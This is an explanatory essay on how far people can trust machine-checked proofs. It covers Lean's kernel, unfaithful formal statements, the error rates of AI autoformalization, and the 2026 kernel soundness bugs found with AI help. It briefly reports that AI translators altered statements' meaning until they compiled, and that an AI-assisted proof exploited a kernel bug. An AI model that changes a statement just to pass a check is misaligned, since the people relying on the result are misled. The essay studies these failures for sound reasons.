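# Trust and documentation for automated theorem provers and formal verification tools

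## What a machine-checked result is and what it means to rely on it

Automated theorem provers and formal verification tools are programs that construct or check logical proofs. Mathematicians use them to establish theorems, and engineers use them to show that software or a chip design meets a written specification. A successful run ends in a short report, such as a tick beside a theorem. People then rely on that report when they cite the theorem, build on it or ship the program.

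Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that computers have to do it. Until recently, people had to write the proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. AI systems now do much of this writing. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI system generated in 11 days. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the zeros of a certain function. Nobody will read either proof from end to end, so anyone who believes these theorems because of the formal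 proofs is relying on a tool's report.

### Three kinds of tool

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs as code, and which checks each step. Lean is the one most popular with mathematicians; Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are others. Lean's reference manual contains about the smallest possible example:

`example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`

The user supplies a claim, `1 + 1 = 2`, and a proof, `rfl`, which is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. Lean computes both sides, gets the same number and accepts the proof. The editor then shows a blue double tick in the margin. The same proof would produce an error for `1 + 1 = 3`. Longer proofs use tactics, small programs that search for the steps so the user doesn't have to write them out.

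An automatic solver needs no proof from the user. Suppose the user enters the constraints that a whole number x is greater than 3, less than 5, and not equal to 4. The solver searches for a value that meets all three and reports "unsat", for unsatisfiable. Without the third constraint, it reports "sat" and gives x = 4. To prove a claim this way, the user enters its negation. The three constraints describe a counterexample to the claim that every whole number strictly between 3 and 5 equals 4, so "unsat" establishes the claim. Anyone can check the "sat" answer by substituting x = 4, but relying on "unsat" means trusting that the search missed nothing, unless the solver also writes out a certificate, a record of its reasoning that another program can check. If the solver gives up, it reports "unknown".

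A program verifier takes a program and a specification. For a function that returns a if a ≥ b and otherwise returns b, the user might specify that the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The verifier turns each path through the code into a logical formula and typically passes the formulas to an automatic solver, which looks for inputs that break the specification. If the solver shows that there are none, the verifier reports success. If the verifier reports failure, the code may be wrong, or the solver may have run out of time. The specification matters as much as the code. If the user had forgotten the last condition, a function that returns |a| + |b| would also pass.

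Proof assistants can verify programs too. Slides from the Lean project (2026) describe how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean and proved a theorem about the result. The theorem states that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data are no larger than a chosen limit. It does not state that the compressed data are smaller, and it does not apply to the C code that most computers run.

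One project can combine several of these tools, and the grounds for confidence can differ at each stage. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a chip design in which Lean checked the step from the specification to the design files. Two later steps compare versions of the circuit. The project used checks based on a SAT solver (an automatic solver for true-or-false constraints) for these steps because no general tool existed for importing Verilog circuit descriptions into Lean.

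### Statement, axioms, kernel and trusted base

The formal statement is the exact claim, in the tool's language, that a proof establishes. For software, it is the specification. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) stresses that a proof assistant certifies a conditional claim, that the conclusion follows from the given hypotheses. A theorem can therefore be valid but useless. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that if nothing can satisfy the hypotheses, the theorem is true but has no content.

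An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists the ones a given theorem depends on. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and according to the manual, a theorem can still show its blue double tick when an earlier result it uses contains a `sorry`. The axiom list reveals this gap by including `sorryAx`. An author can also declare a new axiom, and a theorem that depends on it is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

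The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that checks whether each step follows the rules of the logic. The rest of the software can be large and complex, and it can have bugs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if a tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Nobody needs to trust an AI system that writes proofs either, provided the kernel works. Kernels have had defects, though rarely.

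The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the verified result to hold. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users must trust, lists the soundness of the logic, the program that translates the user's text into the kernel's language, and the hardware and operating system. A theorem about a program depends only on these, but anyone who runs the program also relies on two compilers. Lean's compiler turns the program into C, and a second compiler turns the C into machine code. An error in either could make the running program differ from the one in the theorem.

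### Pollack's two questions

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Robert Pollack (1997) asks what someone should do when given computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a hypothetical example at the time. He separates the question of whether the file is really a derivation in the given formal system from the question of whether the formula at the end of it means what its author claims.

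A machine can check whether something is a derivation, but the reader then has to trust the machine. Pollack's remedy is a separate checker that does no searching and only confirms that each step follows from a rule. Such a program can be short enough for a person to read and understand, so readers can base their trust on their own understanding of the checker. They can also run other people's checkers on the same file. Pollack was answering De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who had argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe theorems gradually, through a social process, and could only take machine proofs on faith or reject them. Independent checking gives the community a way to test those proofs.

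Pollack holds that no machine can settle what the formula means, because that requires comparing the formula with something informal. But the reader has much less to read than the whole proof: the remaining assumptions, the formal statement, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. The reader can skip the intermediate lemmas because, if the checker is sound, they are correct and correctly used.

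A critic named Nielsen found that one condition deep inside the Riemann hypothesis proof, which was supposed to express a geometric fact, was defined as `True`, and concluded that the formalization proved nothing. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive from source and confirmed that the condition is there, but rejected Nielsen's conclusion. The paper's toy example is a certificate with two fields, one holding `True` and the other holding 5 = 2 + 3. A theorem that takes its conclusion from the second field is unaffected by the trivial first field. The theorem depends on its final statement, which Schiller found to be the definition in Mathlib (Lean's shared mathematical library), and on its axioms, which were the standard three.

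Schiller did not rerun the proof through independent checkers, but others did. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both halves of Pollack's problem in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026): experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement, and Lean's official kernel and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

Reading a formal statement can be harder than the corresponding part of reading an ordinary proof, contrary to what Pollack held. He is right about Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes a line or two to state, but not about the classification of finite simple groups, whose AI-generated formal statement rests on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

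### Trust, reliance and calibration

Pollack was concerned with how a person comes to believe a result, while research on automation, mostly about pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, examines what people then do. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which trust guides but does not fully determine, since time and effort also count. Schiller's rebuild took 52 hours on a 20-core machine, and a reader with mild doubts about the proof might well accept it rather than repeat the rebuild.

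Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add two finer measures that suit verification tools. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who is equally confident in a "verified" result whether the tool checked a whole program or one function has poor resolution. Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular parts of a system, as when a user trusts Lean's kernel but not a tactic, or a proof about source code but not the compiled program.

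Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. A program verifier that often fails on correct code could plausibly have the same effect, although their evidence is not about verifiers. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats misuse and disuse as choices between the automation and another method, and finds that people sometimes choose badly because they never noticed they had an alternative.

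Acting on a verified result is right only if the result supports the belief behind the action. For example, a developer who has seen the zlib theorem might want to know whether it shows that users' files will survive compression.

| | The result supports the belief | The result does not support the belief |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer relies on it** | Appropriate reliance: ships the Lean version, within the size limit and with a compiler there is good reason to trust | Over-reliance (misuse): takes the theorem as proof that the original C library is correct |
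| **The developer does not rely on it** | Under-reliance (disuse): spends weeks re-establishing by hand what the theorem already covers | Appropriate caution: goes on testing the C library |

Which cell applies does not depend on the outcome. The developer in the top right cell has over-relied even if the C library never loses a file, because the theorem was no reason to expect that it wouldn't.

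### A bound on the chance of being wrong

The ways in which a belief based on a verified result can fail fit into one inequality:

P(belief wrong) ≤ P(statement wrong) + P(checker wrong) + P(use outside scope)

"Statement wrong" means the formal statement does not express what the user thinks it does. "Checker wrong" means the tool accepted something that does not follow, or that follows only from a false axiom. This includes any fault in the trusted base that could cause such an error. "Use outside scope" means the user applies the result to something it does not cover, such as a different program or an input over the size limit.

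If none of the three failures has happened, the belief is true: the checker was right, so the formal statement is true; the statement means what the user thinks it means, so the informal claim is true; and the use falls within that claim. A wrong belief therefore requires at least one of the failures, and the probability of at least one is no more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent.

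The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the sum behaves.

| Invented case | Statement wrong | Checker wrong | Outside scope | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New theorem with long, little-read definitions | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.021001 |
| Famous conjecture in a vetted library, proof by an author hunting for kernel defects | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0102 |
| Verified compression code inside a large unverified program | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.10501 |

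In each row, one term makes up nearly all of the total. With three terms, the bound lies between the largest term and three times the largest, so reducing the small terms does little to lower it. For the new theorem, a checker a thousand times more reliable would lower the bound by less than one part in 20,000. If a second expert's reading of the definitions cut the first term to 0.005, the bound would fall by more than two thirds.

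The checker's term depends on who is submitting proofs as well as on the checker. Suppose a kernel wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million. That risk is negligible for a mathematician who submits a single honest attempt. But if an automated search submitted ten million different invalid proofs of a false statement, we would expect the kernel to accept about ten.

Pollack doubted that anyone could usefully analyse the probability of error from software bugs in big calculations, and he did not think readers of proofs wanted such a figure. He was probably right about exact values, but choosing where to spend effort only takes a rough idea of which term is largest. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that by 2026 mathematicians trusted the kernel's results and had turned to asking whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. For a developer who compiles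 verified code and links it to unverified code, the third term may well be the largest.

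## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A formal statement can go wrong in two lines. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, gives an example in which the first line introduces the name `FermatsLastTheorem` and the second supplies its meaning:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, the code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Many people would state Fermat's Last Theorem this way from memory, but the theorem is about positive numbers, and the code needs to include that condition.

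Lean compiles the two lines anyway, because they define a statement without proving it. It would reject any attempted proof, so anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and the user sees the same tick as for the intended theorem.

Fidelity is how closely a formal statement matches the intended meaning of its informal counterpart. Ensuring fidelity has become more pressing with autoformalization, in which an AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language and often writes both the statement and the proof.

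### How statements go wrong

Missing hypotheses often come from conventions in the library. A Lean function has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible square matrix as the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected a textbook statement that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook takes for granted that the matrices are invertible, but an AI agent's Lean version left that out. The set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis of the Lean version but does not contain the identity, so the statement, like Buzzard's, is false and cannot be proved.

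Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect. They make a theorem vacuously true, which is the emptiness Gusev and Bernal Neira warn about. A theorem that begins "for every real number x with x² < 0" is true whatever its conclusion. In a real formalization, a reader may notice the contradiction only after combining two definitions from different files. An author can rule it out by proving that at least one object satisfies all the hypotheses.

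Sometimes a single condition is always true and so excludes nothing. Another of the agent's statements concerns when an analytic function g has a logarithm on a region. In the textbook, g must never be zero, and it must turn every loop in the region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the loop condition requires only that a suitable loop exists, and a loop that stays at one point always qualifies. The statement therefore implies that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without 0.

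A formal statement can look correct but rely on a wrong definition. Jireh Loreaux illustrated this with a joke on the Lean community's chat (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). His code states Fermat's Last Theorem in familiar notation, but an earlier line redefines powers so that every power equals 1. The theorem then reduces to 1 + 1 ≠ 1. Loreaux imagined the extra line being somewhere in 500 files. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, guidelines for people announcing Lean proofs, warns of the same trick and adds that a complicated statement named `TheRiemannHypothesis` need not be the Riemann hypothesis.

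A formal statement can also differ from what was meant without any intent to deceive. Pegden's *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports early experiments in which strong AI agents frequently got one buried definition wrong, which changed the meaning of every theorem they were formalizing.

Default values can hide the fact that something does not exist. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a textbook that defines n as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and then does simple algebra with 1/(n + 1). There is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's operator for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation therefore takes n to be 0, and Lean accepts the algebra even though the textbook's n does not exist.

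A theorem can also be weaker than the one readers have in mind. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from the work on the Kepler conjecture. Hales bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. In 2017 Scharf pointed out that c could depend on the packing, while the intended statement has one c for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a c". The loss is small here because, for any one packing, c/r still shrinks to 0 as the ball grows, so the limiting density is at most π/√18 either way. But the weaker version gives no single rate that works for every packing.

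Sometimes the code doesn't state the main theorem at all. Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code in OpenAI's large release of AI-written papers in October 2026. For about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and he suspects that it published while some formalizations were unfinished. A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked Lech's conjecture would be relying on the code for more than it proves.

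### How much there is to read

A Lean expert would spot the problem in Buzzard's two lines at once, because everything in them comes from Lean or Mathlib. Checking a statement takes more work when it needs concepts that Mathlib lacks.

| Formalization | What fixes the meaning | Lean code in all |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | One line, using standard definitions | 13 million lines |
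| A bound on Ramsey numbers (Pegden) | The statement and two short definitions | 12,854 lines, for this and four other theorems |
| Ten results of August 2026 (OpenAI) | 55.6 KB of statements, with 218 local definitions | 20.6 MB of proofs |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | About 5,600 lines of definitions | Over 250,000 lines imported by the file with the statement |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib | No proof, only the statement |

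The definitions for the finite simple groups include those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Most of these definitions are not in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. This reasoning works for many possible errors. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if an error replaced one sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But if an error made one entry include extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and the proof would still succeed.

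Line counts can also mislead, because a short statement can still be hard to check. Kallel and El Louadi measured the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, whose statements are in separate files. The proofs are 379 times as large as the statements, and the longest statement file is under 11 KB. But the statement files define many notions that a reader would rather find in a vetted library. The file on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, defines its own Turing machines and complexity class NP. Another file states a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. That file has 223 lines and 22 local definitions, so checking it takes a specialist in von Neumann algebras who also reads Lean. According to OpenAI's records, AI agents did the review of the whole project.

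Pegden's system, Trellis, is meant to limit how much a person has to read. Before any proof begins, it works out which definitions affect the meaning of the target theorems and shows them to a person. The AI agents can't change an approved definition later without asking again. For the main Ramsey theorem, the person reads about ten lines, but judging them takes some mathematics. The Ramsey number r(s, k) is the least n for which every graph on n vertices contains one of two patterns, and the code defines it with the same least-element operator that returns 0 for an empty set. The definition is right only because Ramsey's theorem guarantees such an n exists.

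### A proved theorem and a correct paper

When a paper comes with Lean code that correctly states its main theorem, readers may conclude that the theorem is true and that the paper's argument is right. Lean's check supports only the first conclusion, because an AI system asked to translate the argument may prove the theorem another way.

Bastounis and colleagues give an example from school algebra, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, although the expression itself equals 1 there. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as Lean code that compiles. It instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the "translation" compiled might have thought the wrong argument was valid. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof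 Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests for this kind of substitution. It edits a written proof, for example by changing a number, and an AI judge decides whether the Lean output keeps the edit or reverts it.

Bastounis and colleagues mainly target OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean formalization. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The difference comes from an infinite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies k. The terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and like 1/|k|⁴ in Lean, where the faster decay requires the extra derivative. The paper's sum still converges, because any exponent above 2 is enough in two dimensions. The Lean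 theorem is therefore weaker than the lemma, but the mismatch doesn't suggest that the lemma is wrong.

Their other detailed example is an inequality used to show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds an integral by a measure of the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean version also involves the gradient of that difference, and its bound is derived through a different chain of inequalities. Neither bound can directly replace the other, but each is sufficient for its own proof.

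Bastounis and colleagues are right that Lean has not checked OpenAI's paper as written. Someone who cites Lemma 8.6 with four extra derivatives is relying on the written argument and its referees. But Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof contains an error. No reply seems to have been published so far, and a defender of the theorem would have little to dispute.

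Their paper also argues that no AI system can translate faithfully in every case. Translating the textbook example about the least n would require the system to determine whether n exists. For polynomial equations in general, that depends on which equations have whole-number solutions, and no algorithm can always decide this, by results on Hilbert's tenth problem. The mathematics is sound, but it concerns the worst case over an infinite family of artificial examples, so it is weak evidence of how often a system will mistranslate an ordinary paper. A translator could also avoid the problem by adding "if such an n exists" to the statement, which leaves the question open and makes the textbook's hidden assumption explicit.

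A separate complaint about the same result concerns the informal problem. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (September 2026) that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". If so, a formal statement could match the official wording exactly and still miss the question most people wanted answered, and better translation would not fix this.

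The distinction between theorem and argument also helps with the dispute over Connes's conjecture. A critic claimed that OpenAI's groups fail the conjecture's condition that every conjugacy class other than the identity's is infinite. Kallel and El Louadi say the disagreement is about whether certain lemmas apply to the groups actually constructed, and that an auditor cannot settle this by reading the statement alone. But they also report that the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If that is right, the kernel has already settled the matter, since it would have rejected any lemma applied where its hypotheses don't hold. A specialist still has to check whether the other 20 or so definitions mean what they should.

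### How often AI translations are unfaithful

The most detailed recent measurements come from Zhang and colleagues, who took 227 statements in algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis from four university textbooks. They asked AI systems to translate each statement into Lean, without a proof. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled, meaning that it was well formed, and if two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 after comparing it with the original.

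The researchers compared these judges with three human reviewers, who assessed a random sample of 59 translations by another system without seeing the judges' grades. The two-judge rule agreed with the reviewers' majority on 54 of the translations (91.5%). It rejected three that the majority considered faithful, and the majority disagreed with two of the 46 it accepted.

| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Rejections confirmed as translation errors |
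|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

Human reviewers made the confirmations for the GPT-5.2 agent, and two newer AI models made the others. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

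The agent's tools explain much of its large gap. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 only the compiler's error messages and let it try again, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203. The number accepted as faithful rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and failed the fidelity test also rose, from 9 to 76. A system that revises a statement until it compiles will sometimes remove the errors by changing the statement's meaning.

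The newer models do much better, and most of their rejections seem to be the judge's fault. This is what one would expect when good translators meet an imperfect judge. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

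If f and m are both 10%, this comes to 79% for a system that is wrong 30% of the time, and 8% for a system that is wrong 1% of the time. Someone who relies on an accepted translation needs to know instead the share of accepted translations that are wrong, which is em / [em + (1 − e)(1 − f)]. With the same judge, that is about 4.5% for the first system and 0.1% for the second.

Nobody knows the true error rates of the two newer models, because the researchers did not review the translations that the judge accepted. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work. The test covers mostly undergraduate mathematics and only single statements, while many of the worst failures come from definitions. *MathAtlas* (2026) addresses both limits by scoring graduate-level statements and definitions. It counts a translation as correct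 only if it compiles and is faithful.

Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of the 227 textbook statements as either false as written or missing context lost in extraction. A system can copy such a statement literally or repair it, and a judge might reasonably reject either version.

### How well people read formal specifications

The usual safeguard is to have a person read the formal statement. The Lean community's guidelines require that a Lean expert be able to confirm the statement of any theorem that Mathlib does not already state. Siu, Leahy and Mann's *STL* (2023) tested how well people do this kind of checking on software specifications.

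The study used signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how a system behaves over time, such as "stay out of this zone between seconds 5 and 10". Its 62 participants checked plans for a simplified game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed a starting position and a specification, and the participant had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each participant did 30 cases and was paid for each correct answer. The specification appeared as a formula, as rules in English or as a decision tree, and the format varied from case to case.

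The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did tend to answer "valid". They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, and the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss. Both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped after finding one winning plan, when the task was to consider every plan. A reader who tests Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem on a few positive numbers makes the same mistake.

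Putting the rules into English did not significantly improve scores, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. Self-rated familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with score (0.28). But the 13 participants who called themselves familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence would be a poor guide to whether to accept their verdict.

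These results don't transfer directly to a mathematician reading Lean. The game was new to everyone, most participants had little relevant training, and a wrong answer cost them less than a dollar. Trained readers did better, but unevenly, in earlier studies that Siu and colleagues summarise. In one, students on a specification course interpreted symbols of the language Z correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Siu and colleagues also found a weaker bias towards "valid" when they reanalysed data from people who already knew a related logic.

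Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study is a closer comparison, since its reviewers read Lean translations of textbook mathematics. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases in the random sample, and on 70% to 75% in the harder set of translations that the AI judge had rejected. Some disagreements were about what counts as faithful, for instance whether a statement can leave out a property that an object's type already guarantees. But the majority also missed plain errors, such as a translation that dropped the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the statement is false. An AI reviewer with access to Lean caught that error.

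### Whether machines can check fidelity

Pollack thought that no program could check whether a formal statement says what was meant, and Kallel and El Louadi reach the same view by building on Fetzer's 1988 argument about program verification. Suppose S is a formal statement and Q is the informal question it is meant to express. A program can prove things only about formal objects, so to prove that S means Q, it needs a formal version of Q, call it S′. Then someone has to ask whether S′ means Q, which is the original question again. However many formal versions we add, a person eventually has to judge whether a formal object means an informal thing.

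Zhang and colleagues took 40 translations that an expert had confirmed and tried to prove in Lean that other translations of the same statements were equivalent to them. They succeeded for 113 of 183 pairs. If a confirmed translation is true exactly when the intended claim is, so is any translation equivalent to it. The proofs therefore removed the need for an expert to read those 113 translations, but they are evidence of fidelity only because an expert had read the original 40.

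The regress applies less neatly to AI judges, because a language model can compare a Lean statement with English directly, without a formal version of the English. Its opinion, like a human reader's, has some error rate. So the regress rules out a proof of fidelity but still allows machine-made evidence of it. Kallel and El Louadi go too far when they say that no tool can do this part of the work, since an AI reviewer found errors that most of the human reviewers had missed.

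So far, people have measured how good an AI judge is by comparing it with human labels. This means that humans still have to judge whether formal statements say what was meant, but only for the sample used to test the judge. Results on that sample may also be a poor guide to how the judge does on harder material. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for fidelity. According to comments that Bastounis and colleagues collected, one Lean user looked through a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Using several AI judges helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

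Kallel and El Louadi also claim that the cost of a competent audit will not fall and that the supply of experts is fixed, at least for some years. They overlook how much one audit can cover when people share definitions. In the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic, people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line goal, and AI agents wrote and checked the intermediate statements. One line was enough because the concepts in it were already standard. If experts vetted the definitions of the sporadic groups and put them into Mathlib, every later theorem about those groups could use them without readers having to check them again.

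## How proof checkers work and how they have failed

An invalid proof establishes nothing, even if the formal statement is faithful. The kernel is meant to prevent the proof assistant from accepting such a proof. Developers build kernels in two main ways, only one of which produces a proof that other programs can recheck.

### Protected theorems and stored proofs

In the 1970s Robin Milner designed the programming language ML for building proof assistants. His approach, called LCF after one of his systems, makes "theorem" a type of data that only the kernel can create. The kernel supplies a function for each rule of the logic. One function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The rest of the system can call these functions in any order, but ML rejects code that would make a theorem any other way. Isabelle and HOL Light work like this. They don't need to keep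 the steps of a proof, since a theorem can exist only if the kernel's functions produced it.

Lean and Rocq store each proof as an expression, called a proof object. This one proves in Lean that "A and B" implies "B and A":

`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The proof is a function that takes `h`, a proof of "A and B", and returns its two halves in the opposite order. The kernel infers that `h.2` proves B and `h.1` proves A, so the pair proves "B and A", which matches the statement. A compiler similarly checks that a function meant to return a number does return one.

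Stored proofs can be long. In the discussion thread for *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), one participant counted 572 lines in the exported proof that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, including the definitions it uses. But storing proofs lets anyone write an independent checker that reads the export, as Pollack recommended. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

The kernels of Lean and Rocq also do more, because their logic, dependent type theory, has more built in. When a user defines a new type, such as trees, Lean's kernel generates the matching induction principle. Rocq's kernel checks that every recursive definition eventually stops. Several of the 2026 bugs were in code for tasks like these.

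### The bugs of 2026

Kernels used to have a very good record. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying Lean's kernel, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, in its entire release history. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, says that few turned up in later years until AI models became very good at finding them in 2026 (Breitner, 2026, in *Riemann con leche*).

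In 2026, people working with Anthropic's Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. Two Rocq flaws that the software company Red Hat registered as security vulnerabilities in August are examples of such bugs.

One bug was in the guard checker, the code that confirms that recursive definitions stop. Without this check, a "proof" of any statement could simply refer to itself. Red Hat (2026) explains that when several functions call one another, the checker could treat an argument as unchanging without looking at the calls between them. It therefore accepted some definitions that never stop, which led to a proof of `False`, the statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* adds that the proof needed no axioms or unsafe settings, so listing its axioms would not have revealed the problem. Coq 8.20 introduced the bug, and Rocq 9.2.0 fixed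 it.

The other flaw involved a check that types sit in a hierarchy of levels, which rules out paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. Users can turn the check off for part of a file. When that part ended, Rocq reported that the check was on again, but it was still off in the kernel, which kept a second copy of the setting (Red Hat, 2026).

Lean's developers released their first fix of the summer on 22 July. Patrick Hulin, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had found that the kernel did not check certain definitions for free variables, which are names that refer to nothing. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

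The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1, whatever number you start with. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of `False`. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives the details in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

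The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes each contain a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these into simpler types, and in doing so it dropped any parameter that the type's contents never mention. An invalid expression used as that parameter could therefore go unchecked. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but users can also write programs that send definitions straight to the kernel.

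The copy of nanoda was a week old, and it failed because of an unrelated bug. It checked the parameter that Lean's kernel dropped, but when an expression extracted a field from a structure, it did not check the name of the structure's type. The false proof put an expression with a wrong type name in the place that Lean's kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug the week before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

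Some people suggested restricting which programs can send definitions to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself. He expected more such exploits, commenting that "This is going to keep happening" (Openwall, 2026).

Within days, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI found several more bugs in the kernel using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's developers had fixed them by 1 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes another set of fixes that they released on 21 August.

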